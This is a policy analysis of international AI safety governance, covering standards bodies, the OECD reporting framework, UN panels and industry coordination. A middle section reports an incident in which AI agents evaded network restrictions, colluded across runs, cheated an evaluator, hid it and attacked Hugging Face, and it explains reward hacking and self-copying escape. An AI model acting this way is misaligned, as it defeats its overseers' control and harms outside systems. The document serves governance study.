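SC 42 is easy to criticize for being slow and relying on its members to start work. The institutes ran three joint tests and published a guide in less time than ISO/IEC 42001 took to complete after its project plan. Committees normally revise a standard only about every five years, and they wait for members to propose work instead of setting their own agenda. If a test for dangerous abilities took three years to approve, the models it was written for would probably no longer be in use.

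ISO and the IEC have tightened their deadlines. Rossi (2026) explained in a letter to members, *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, that staff will now automatically cancel a project that does not reach the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year for an international standard. ISO/IEC 42001 was 38 months past its project plan by publication, so it would have been close to the limit. Cancelling late projects may discourage delay, but it does not make disagreements easier to settle. Time that laboratories spend comparing results does not count towards the deadline, which helps with evaluation methods, since the institutes' joint tests showed how much such comparisons can reveal.

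Committees can also choose a faster type of document:

- A *technical specification* suits a subject that is still developing. It can contain requirements and needs two-thirds of the participating members voting, but it skips the enquiry.
- A *publicly available specification* meets an urgent need. It requires only a simple majority in an eight-week vote, and it can be a document that an outside organisation has already published.
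- A *technical report* contains information but no requirements, and also needs a simple majority.

Publicly available specifications are the most promising of these for frontier safety. If the institutes finished a guide to testing agents, SC 42's chair could put it to a vote without starting a new draft. The new rules also replaced two older fast routes with a single adoption process that lets recognised outside bodies and liaison organisations submit existing documents. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, is already a liaison organisation of SC 42. The institutes' network is not on ISO's list, but its members can send experts through their national bodies.

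Speed has drawbacks here too. A simple majority can leave up to half the voters opposed, and competing specifications can exist on the same subject. That may be acceptable for a test method that experts expect to replace within a year, but such a specification would be a poor basis for a regulation that fines companies.

Some standards do not need to change as quickly as AI models do. The definition of an incident or the list of details that a test report must contain can stay useful for years, and developers in China and America both gain from using the same terms for them. Consensus is too slow for the tests themselves, so a sensible division would leave those to bodies that can revise them quickly and give SC 42 the vocabulary and the reporting format.

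### The OECD and the Hiroshima reports

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, asks AI developers the same questions about their safety practices and publishes their answers. This lets people compare developers without waiting for engineers to agree on a technical standard.

The questions come from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023. Just before the Bletchley summit, the G7 released a voluntary code of conduct that lists eleven actions for developers, such as testing models before release, reporting incidents and protecting models from theft. Japan then brought in governments outside the G7 through a Friends Group, which had 49 countries and regions when it started in May 2024. The G7 asked the OECD to find a way to track what companies did, and the OECD opened its reporting framework in February 2025.

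A company fills in a seven-part questionnaire on how it identifies risks, how it manages them and protects its systems, what it publishes about its models, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it marks AI-generated content, what safety research it supports, and how its work benefits society. The OECD publishes the answers online, and the company can update them later.

Twenty organisations reported in the first round, in April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, as well as many Japanese companies, such as Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank. Meta, xAI and the main Chinese developers did not take part. Japan's role in starting the process probably explains why so many Japanese companies joined, even though few of them build frontier models.

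| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Hiroshima report |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the requirements | National standards bodies, by vote | G7 governments and the OECD |
| Who checks the company | An outside auditor | Nobody, as a condition of publication |
| What the public usually sees | The certificate and what it covers | The company's answers |
| What a reader can compare | Which organisations have a conforming system | Which practices each organisation describes |

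Readers can compare two developers' answers to the same question and see, for example, whether both use outside testers. That was much harder when each company published its own policy in its own format. But most answers are in the company's own words, so one developer may use "external red teaming" to describe a week of work by two contractors, while another uses it for months of testing by a government institute. The reports contain no common test score, so readers cannot tell from them whose safeguards work better.

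The range of companies makes comparison harder. A telecoms company that adapts other people's models faces different risks from a laboratory that trains its own, so a short answer from the telecoms company may be adequate. The questionnaire also mostly concerns the organisation, so the answers reveal little about how precautions differ between models.

These reports are still worth more than a signature on a declaration, because journalists and former employees can check specific public statements, and American consumer-protection law lets authorities act against companies that deceive the public. Companies therefore have some reason to be accurate, but just as much reason to be vague.

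The OECD has begun to work with SC 42, whose programme now includes a project the OECD proposed. The project is probably the one on reporting AI incidents, a subject on which the OECD has published its own framework. Such work is needed, because most of the countries that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed were relatively weak on verification. If SC 42 agreed on what counts as an incident and how to grade its severity, the OECD could ask companies how many incidents they had at each level instead of asking them to describe their procedures. Readers could then compare companies with one another and from year to year.

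## The United Nations and the scientific panels

The United Nations has 193 members, almost every government in the world, compared with 38 in the OECD and ten in the institutes' network. Most UN members keep diplomats in New York and Geneva who routinely attend its meetings. A small country can accept a UN invitation without seeming to choose between Washington and Beijing, which is harder when the invitation comes from Pax Silica or WAICO.

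Near-universal membership also makes agreement harder. Governments without an AI industry often care more about getting training and computing power than about setting test thresholds, while those with frontier developers have secrets and commercial interests to protect. The General Assembly gives every member a vote, but its resolutions on AI are not binding. The fifteen-member Security Council can impose binding obligations, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto them.

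### Forty scientists and a recorded vote

UN members agreed in September 2024 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. The General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025, when it adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The text limits both to non-military AI, so the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cannot assess autonomous weapons.

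The Secretary-General, António Guterres, ran an open call and recommended 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. They came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Guterres had to consider candidates' expertise, region and gender, and how technologically developed their countries were. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, so Americans and Chinese together can hold at most four of the 40 seats. UN employees could not apply, and all candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest.

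The General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States, which had let the founding resolution pass six months earlier, insisted on a recorded vote and voted against, along with Paraguay. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Few American allies agreed, and the EU, Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined a statement welcoming the panel. Ukraine also joined the statement but abstained from the vote, objecting that the Russian nominee helped to manage a state-owned bank. Tunisia also abstained, and the other 72 UN member states cast no recorded vote.

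The panel produces a yearly report and shorter briefs, which the resolution says must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, it can tell governments that testers often fail to notice when a model hides an ability, but it is not supposed to tell them to make outside testing compulsory. The panel's first co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations in the first report because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

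In return, the scientists have considerable freedom, because no government or UN official has to approve their findings. Funding could be a weak point, because the Assembly gave the panel no new budget. Instead, it encouraged states, companies and foundations to make donations, which must be made public. If a frontier developer became a large donor, critics would have an easy reason to doubt the panel's reports.

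### The brief on loss of control

The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, concerns the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio says that three conditions that could lead to loss of control came together in this incident: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal and an environment that allows it.

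Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated across runs that were supposed to be separate. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of two companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

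Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's distinction between two kinds of failure. An ordinary AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misreads a request, and better training usually helps. A misaligned agent takes many steps that all serve a goal its user does not want. Improving its planning can make matters worse, because it then pursues the wrong goal more effectively. Such goals can arise through *reward hacking*, in which a system learns to earn its training reward in a way its designers did not intend, such as fooling the scorer instead of doing the task.

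The panel offers two explanations for the incident, which could both be true, and each would call for a different safety standard. The first is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. Engineers already know how to isolate a test network and protect passwords, so a standards committee could write those rules now. The second, which the panel considers more serious, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and knowingly break safety instructions. A standard would then need a reliable test of what an agent is trying to do, but the institutes' July guide does not cover how to measure a model's tendencies.

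The brief is limited as evidence because the panel cannot inspect companies and relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and other research. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. Its point that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern is more useful for international standards, because it is a good argument for sharing reports across borders. The panel describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity deal with similar problems, but leaves governments to decide what to copy.

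Guterres can go further than the scientists. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that on the day of the brief he both supported it and welcomed the Finnish and Norwegian declaration, which raises the possibility of a new international institution.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it and reported delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service counted more than 170 countries. Tanner and colleagues say all 193 UN members took part, but they are probably counting the countries that could attend rather than those that did. Even the lowest figure is well above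 the attendance at China's conference in Shanghai later that month.

The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom and wanted a credible, independent scientific baseline.

Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first. Most of the others, such as companies and researchers, put safety first. Developing countries had pressed for capacity-building from the beginning. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that when the Assembly created the dialogue in 2025, Iraq's delegate, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries, said the bloc had been flexible in the negotiations but had not given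 up its demand for robust capacity-building. In Geneva the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for money and measurable progress, according to its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

Governments that ask for help building AI capacity have a case. According to the panel's first report, about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. Some kinds of capacity serve both safety and development. A regulator in Senegal that cannot run an evaluation has to take a developer's word for the result, so training testers there helps with both. A data centre for local start-ups may be just as welcome but does much less for safety.

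The main result was the chairs' summary, which no government had to sign. In it, the chairs report growing agreement in four areas: the benefits and wider effects of AI, the gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need to cooperate. These areas are broad enough that the United States could accept much of the text and still oppose any particular rule.

The "Dialogue of Dialogues", a proposal to connect existing initiatives, is more practical. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, acknowledges that the proposal could not bind the United States or China, but argues that it could help other countries make their rules compatible. Costa Rica suggested aiming for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House thinks shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident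 reports and tests in several languages could achieve this. SC 42, the OECD and the institutes are already working on parts of that list, so the UN would contribute by bringing in countries that have no place in those bodies.

Governments left the harder work for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Its chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. That would be the first text in the process negotiated between governments, and so the first real test of their commitment. The Assembly can then decide, in its session starting in September 2027, whether to continue the panel and the dialogue. The panel's members serve until February 2029, but the dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. A new Secretary-General will also have replaced Guterres by then. Chatham House notes that the successor could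 not abolish the dialogue but might give it less attention.

### The Security Council hears from the companies

France brought AI to the Security Council on 23 September 2026, two days after the panel's brief. The Council had already discussed AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and Bengio had briefed it in 2025. This time he spoke alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Altman and Amodei, who head two leading frontier developers, told governments that AI might escape human control, shortly after an incident involving one of their companies.

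Amodei made the most specific requests. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he suggested narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that he wanted verification and international reporting of serious incidents.

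The ban on using AI to develop biological weapons is the easiest of these measures to agree on because most states have already made a similar promise. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any method, including with AI. A new agreement would add little unless it also required developers to test models for the ability to help make these weapons and to keep safeguards on those models. The convention also has no inspection system that could be used to check compliance.

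Delangue agreed that companies should disclose more about incidents but saw the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries as the biggest danger. He said Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American models had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. His example complicates the case for strict safeguards, since filters that stop attackers can also get in the way of people defending against them.

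The governments remained divided. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted the Council to help countries share good practice and build expertise at home, without a "global regulatory scheme". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. France could arrange for all of them to hear the same warning because it chaired the Council. The Council would need nine votes and no American or Chinese veto to make Amodei's list binding.

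### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began at Bletchley Park, two years before the UN panel. Britain, with the support of the governments there, commissioned a summary of the science on the risks of advanced AI and chose Bengio to lead it. Scientists wrote the text, and the report is the clearest example of scientists bringing states together on AI safety, although a government sent the invitations.

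Participating governments nominated representatives to an advisory panel covering thirty countries, the EU and the UN. The representatives could comment on drafts, but Britain gave the chair full editorial control (Pouget, Dennis et al., *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, 2024). Bengio could therefore publish a finding that a government disliked, and the government could put its objection on record. Ireland's representative did so in the interim version of May 2024, in a short dissent that called the general tone "excessively negative". The report also describes disagreements among researchers in its main text, so readers can distinguish settled results from disputed forecasts.

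This arrangement largely explains why governments accepted the report. They had asked for it, it makes no policy recommendations, and none of them had to approve its text. A minister could welcome the report in Seoul without acting on it at home, so a government's support for the report is weak evidence that the government agrees with it.

The method has drawbacks. Most of the countries involved were rich, and Bengio's team could use only published sources. It therefore could not cite what AISI had learned from confidential tests of unreleased models, though some of that information would have been more current than anything in print.

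The United States supported the interim version and the first full edition, which came out in January 2025 but was written largely under President Biden. It declined to back the second edition in February 2026, as Bengio confirmed at the time. That edition came out with other governments' support because the chair did not need American consent.

That same month, the United States voted against the UN panel and then endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration. It seems to have been more comfortable with a vague political text than with a group of scientists who could publish inconvenient findings in its name.

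The Safety Report's effect on standards is harder to show. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion in which anonymous participants mentioned two possible cases. California's Senate Bill 53 has rules for reporting incidents in four categories of risk, which draw on the Safety Report and on the state's own study of frontier AI. The Safety Report's division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks also appears in Chinese AI law. If these accounts are right, legislators in two rival countries are using some of the same categories, which would make their incident figures easier to compare.

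Shared categories are a modest form of influence. Legislators did not take a test or threshold from the report in either example. The EU's code of practice may be a third case, because Bengio led its group on technical safeguards while also leading the Safety Report. He presumably brought the same evidence to both, but he could have done that without a report.

### Scientists outside official channels

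Bengio also helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety, private meetings of Chinese and Western scientists. He convened the first with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. It took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England, a few weeks before the Bletchley summit. Meetings in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai followed.

The participants speak only for themselves, so they can sign statements their governments would not. At Ditchley they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which no government had demanded. Diplomats call this kind of contact "track two". An earlier example is the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists began discussing nuclear weapons in 1957.

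Parts of one proposal reappeared in an official text. In March 2024 the Beijing meeting agreed on five red lines that AI systems should not cross. The first was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Two months later, ministers in Seoul listed abilities that could make a model's risks severe, including autonomous replication and adaptation "without explicit human approval or permission". Their statement also mentions deception and help with weapons of mass destruction, both of which the scientists had named.

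The two texts are very similar, and the idea could easily have passed from the first to the second through Bengio, who signed the first and presented his interim report at the Seoul summit. But both groups could also have taken it from elsewhere. Evaluators in California had been testing models for autonomous replication since early 2023, and Anthropic's first safety policy covered it that September. Only the drafting papers from Seoul could show which happened.

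The proposal also became weaker, as the ministers promised only thresholds instead of the prohibition the scientists wanted. China did not sign the Seoul statement, so the text that most resembles the Beijing red lines lacks the Chinese government's support. Chinese scientists may have had more influence in China, where Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI later included red lines in their own framework.

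### One chair, two assessments

Bengio now leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Pouget and colleagues argued in August 2024 that the world needed two assessments, because no single one could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to everybody. They wanted the UN's version to resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which governments approve the summary of each report line by line. This process takes years, but governments find it hard to disown a text they have approved. Under their proposal, independent scientists would also produce a quicker yearly report on advanced AI alone.

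| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks of advanced AI | Benefits, risks and effects of all non-military AI | Climate change |
| Governments' role | About thirty advise on drafts | The General Assembly appoints the members | 195 approve the summary line by line |
| Who controls the text | The chair | The panel | Scientists and governments together |
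| How often | About once a year | Once a year, plus briefs | Every five to seven years |

The Assembly departed from what Pouget and colleagues had proposed in 2024. Its panel is also independent and reports every year, so the two assessments are more alike than they had intended. They had warned that a purely scientific UN process might dilute the discussion of AI risks and still fail to win the political support that comes from involving governments.

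The first of those fears looks exaggerated so far. The panel's first report covers subjects from culture to child safety, but its first brief dealt with loss of control. The brief appeared about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which is faster than an IPCC-style process could have produced it. The second fear has more support. Because governments do not approve the findings, they can praise the panel's independence and then disregard its work. The American vote also shows that even the appointment of scientists can become a political dispute.

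Some of the participants Tanner and colleagues heard from thought the two reports were converging on similar issues, including biological risks, job losses and the weakness of safety checks before release. This agreement should increase confidence in the findings only a little, because the two scientific bodies share a leader and draw on much of the same research. If Bengio's judgement on loss of control is too pessimistic, as some researchers believe, both assessments could share that bias.

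The Safety Report and the UN panel reach different governments. About thirty countries had a representative advising on the Safety Report, while every UN member can question the panel's co-chairs in the General Assembly. A minister from a country that was not at the Bletchley summit can cite the panel without relying on a British project. The two may still compete for money and experts' time, especially if donors see little difference between them. A clearer division of work would help. The Safety Report could concentrate on technical evidence about frontier models, and the panel could examine what that evidence means for countries that use those models but do not build them.

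## AI companies as conveners

Frontier developers control most of what a coalition on safety standards needs to see. They have the newest models, the engineers who trained them and the results of their own tests. The UN panel had to write its brief on the Hugging Face incident from published accounts because it has no right to inspect OpenAI. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders struggle to judge how fast AI is advancing because most of the research happens inside the leading companies.

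Developers are also usually the first to learn of incidents, but not always. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its platform four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Each developer also has reasons to want a standard that suits it. A company with a large safety team can meet expensive testing requirements that would hold back a start-up. The leading developer loses little if everyone slows down equally, while one a year behind would prefer a rule that stops only the most capable models. Many companies would rather have no precise rule. Mengesha argues that they resist fixed triggers because these limit managers' later decisions, and because ambiguity gives companies more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

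### The promises made in Seoul

Governments convened the meeting that produced AI developers' most widely signed promise. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. Infosecurity Magazine listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with Mistral AI, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, two South Korean companies and China's Zhipu. Zhipu joined the commitments, but the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement the next day. By 7 February 2025 Britain had added four more companies, two of them Chinese, to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

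According to Computer Weekly, the companies promised to assess risks at every stage of a model's life, set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough, and agreed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve of the twenty signatories as having such a policy. The twelve included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none of the Chinese signatories. Mistral AI was not among them either, although it accepted a similar duty when it signed the EU's Code of Practice.

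A promise to publish is the easiest kind to check, because anyone can see whether the document exists. Developers had done less well on earlier promises to give access to their models. Four agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not given Britain's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

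Companies can also rewrite their published frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protection. Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

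A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the world may get the same dangerous model a few months later from someone less careful. But the new condition doesn't work well if every developer adopts it. Suppose two developers each promise to pause only when they are at least six months ahead of the other. If they are two months apart, neither has to pause, even if each would prefer that both stopped.

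The Seoul promise has no exception for companies with close rivals. Anthropic has not necessarily broken it, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides what counts as enough protection. No outside body can rule on whether a company has broken the promise.

A company can also misjudge whether its models have crossed its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

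### The Frontier Model Forum

AI companies have their own standing body, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that its members fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The founders and several philanthropists also set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research.

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information, announced in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers deciding what they could tell one another. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

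- Vulnerabilities are flaws that someone could exploit, such as a new jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data.
- Threats include attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and the signs by which another company could recognise them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Frontier Model Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*. The copying is done by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Sharing detection methods serves safety, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it also protects the three companies' business.

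The Forum includes no Chinese developers, and it can hardly invite them into its discussions while helping its members defend themselves against Chinese companies. Yet Chinese developers may need the Forum's warnings as much as anyone. If an American developer found that a common training method taught models to help with biological weapons, the warning would not reach DeepSeek or Alibaba through the Forum. Mistral AI and Elon Musk's xAI were also outside the Forum when its members signed their agreement.

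In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) warned against confusing information sharing with the related tasks of incident reporting and incident response. Reporting goes one way, usually from a company to a public authority, within a set period after the event. Response happens in real time and involves everyone who has to contain the damage. The distinction is useful when writing a standard, because a regulator may need a full account within fifteen days, while another developer may need one technical detail within an hour.

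The Frontier Model Forum has also published technical reports on testing for dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors. The reports give smaller developers an idea of what the largest ones do. NIST hosts Forum material on its website, but this does not mean that NIST has adopted it.

So far, no regulator or non-member has clearly used a Forum report as its standard. Many developers now have policies with thresholds, but these began at individual companies and spread through the Seoul commitments and the EU's code. The Forum has been more useful as a broker, giving rivals a way to share warnings they might otherwise keep to themselves.

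### Amodei's three steps

By September 2026, some people inside the companies wanted to coordinate on more than warnings. Employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Frontier developers compete hard for such staff, so their chief executives have reason to listen to them.

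A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) linked to the employees' letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and adopted its phrase. He wanted companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, without halting training. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of misaligned agents could cooperate. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

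Amodei had seen little point in the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He thinks that current models would make an extra year or two valuable. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
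2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

The second step could use checkpoints. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives the example of a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate. Its developer would have to pass agreed alignment checks before developing or deploying it further. Companies could also restrict computing power, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI.

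Miller (2026) reported in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of Amodei's plan within hours. Few governments could have got a response from all three so quickly. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The plan's second step needs Washington's help, and its third needs both the US and Chinese governments.

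By early December only the first step was under way. The companies had announced no joint limit on training or the pace of progress.

### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but their arrangements differ greatly. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that METR had begun to receive such access (*An update on independent evaluators*). According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

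OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, whom it introduced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also describe the work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the terms of all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
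|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; can publish without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Limited access; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redactions |
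| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

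OpenAI's programme falls well short of what Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale says that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz says that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was a central purpose of Amodei's first step. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

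OpenAI's staff may also hesitate to speak frankly. In October the company dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what deeper access to a developer can reveal. It grew out of an arrangement that began before Amodei's pledge. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Governments and the public had no comparable outside estimate of what was happening inside a leading developer.

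Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the findings harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help others go faster. He may well be right, but readers have to trust METR as a result. METR now works inside two rival companies and knows things about each that the other would like to know. This could make it an unusually powerful broker, though its confidentiality agreements limit what it can share.

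### Competition law and rivalry

A company can admit evaluators on its own, but a joint slowdown requires an agreement between competitors. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts judge some agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. They treat others, such as price-fixing and bare restrictions on output, as illegal *per se*, without this weighing.

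An agreement among AI companies to slow development could look like a restriction on output under antitrust law, and good intentions may not make it legal. In a 1978 case, an American engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence.

The antitrust risk therefore depends on the form of the agreement. If two developers agree that neither will train a larger model before June, a court might treat that as a bare restriction on competition. The risk is much lower if they fund joint research on safeguards and each sets its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, but Holland & Knight consider it only partial protection for a pacing agreement.

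Amodei suggested government mediation or a waiver of competition law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The suspicion is understandable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop models could also use those discussions to cut costs or keep out newcomers. An American waiver also would not bind competition authorities in Europe or Asia. Regulation would make a waiver unnecessary, because companies that obey the same law need no agreement with one another, but the Trump administration opposes regulation.

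Legal permission would not remove the rivalry. Anthropic and OpenAI want the same customers and investors, and Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published his essay. A developer that slows down also has to believe the others are doing the same. Embedded evaluators could help if they used comparable methods and could report that a company had kept to an agreed limit. The short assessments at OpenAI are not designed to do that.

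Mengesha identified a different weakness in March 2026, before these proposals. Company policies focus on preventing dangerous releases and contain little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. One of his examples is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself. Cloud providers might have to find the copies while the developer works out what the model can do and a government decides whom to warn, but they have not agreed on who would do what.

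One proposal is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of possible emergencies, and each developer, cloud provider and agency would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. The authority could then check the plans for gaps and contradictions. If a developer planned to wait for a cloud provider to shut down a model while the provider planned to wait for the developer, the registry would expose the problem before an emergency.

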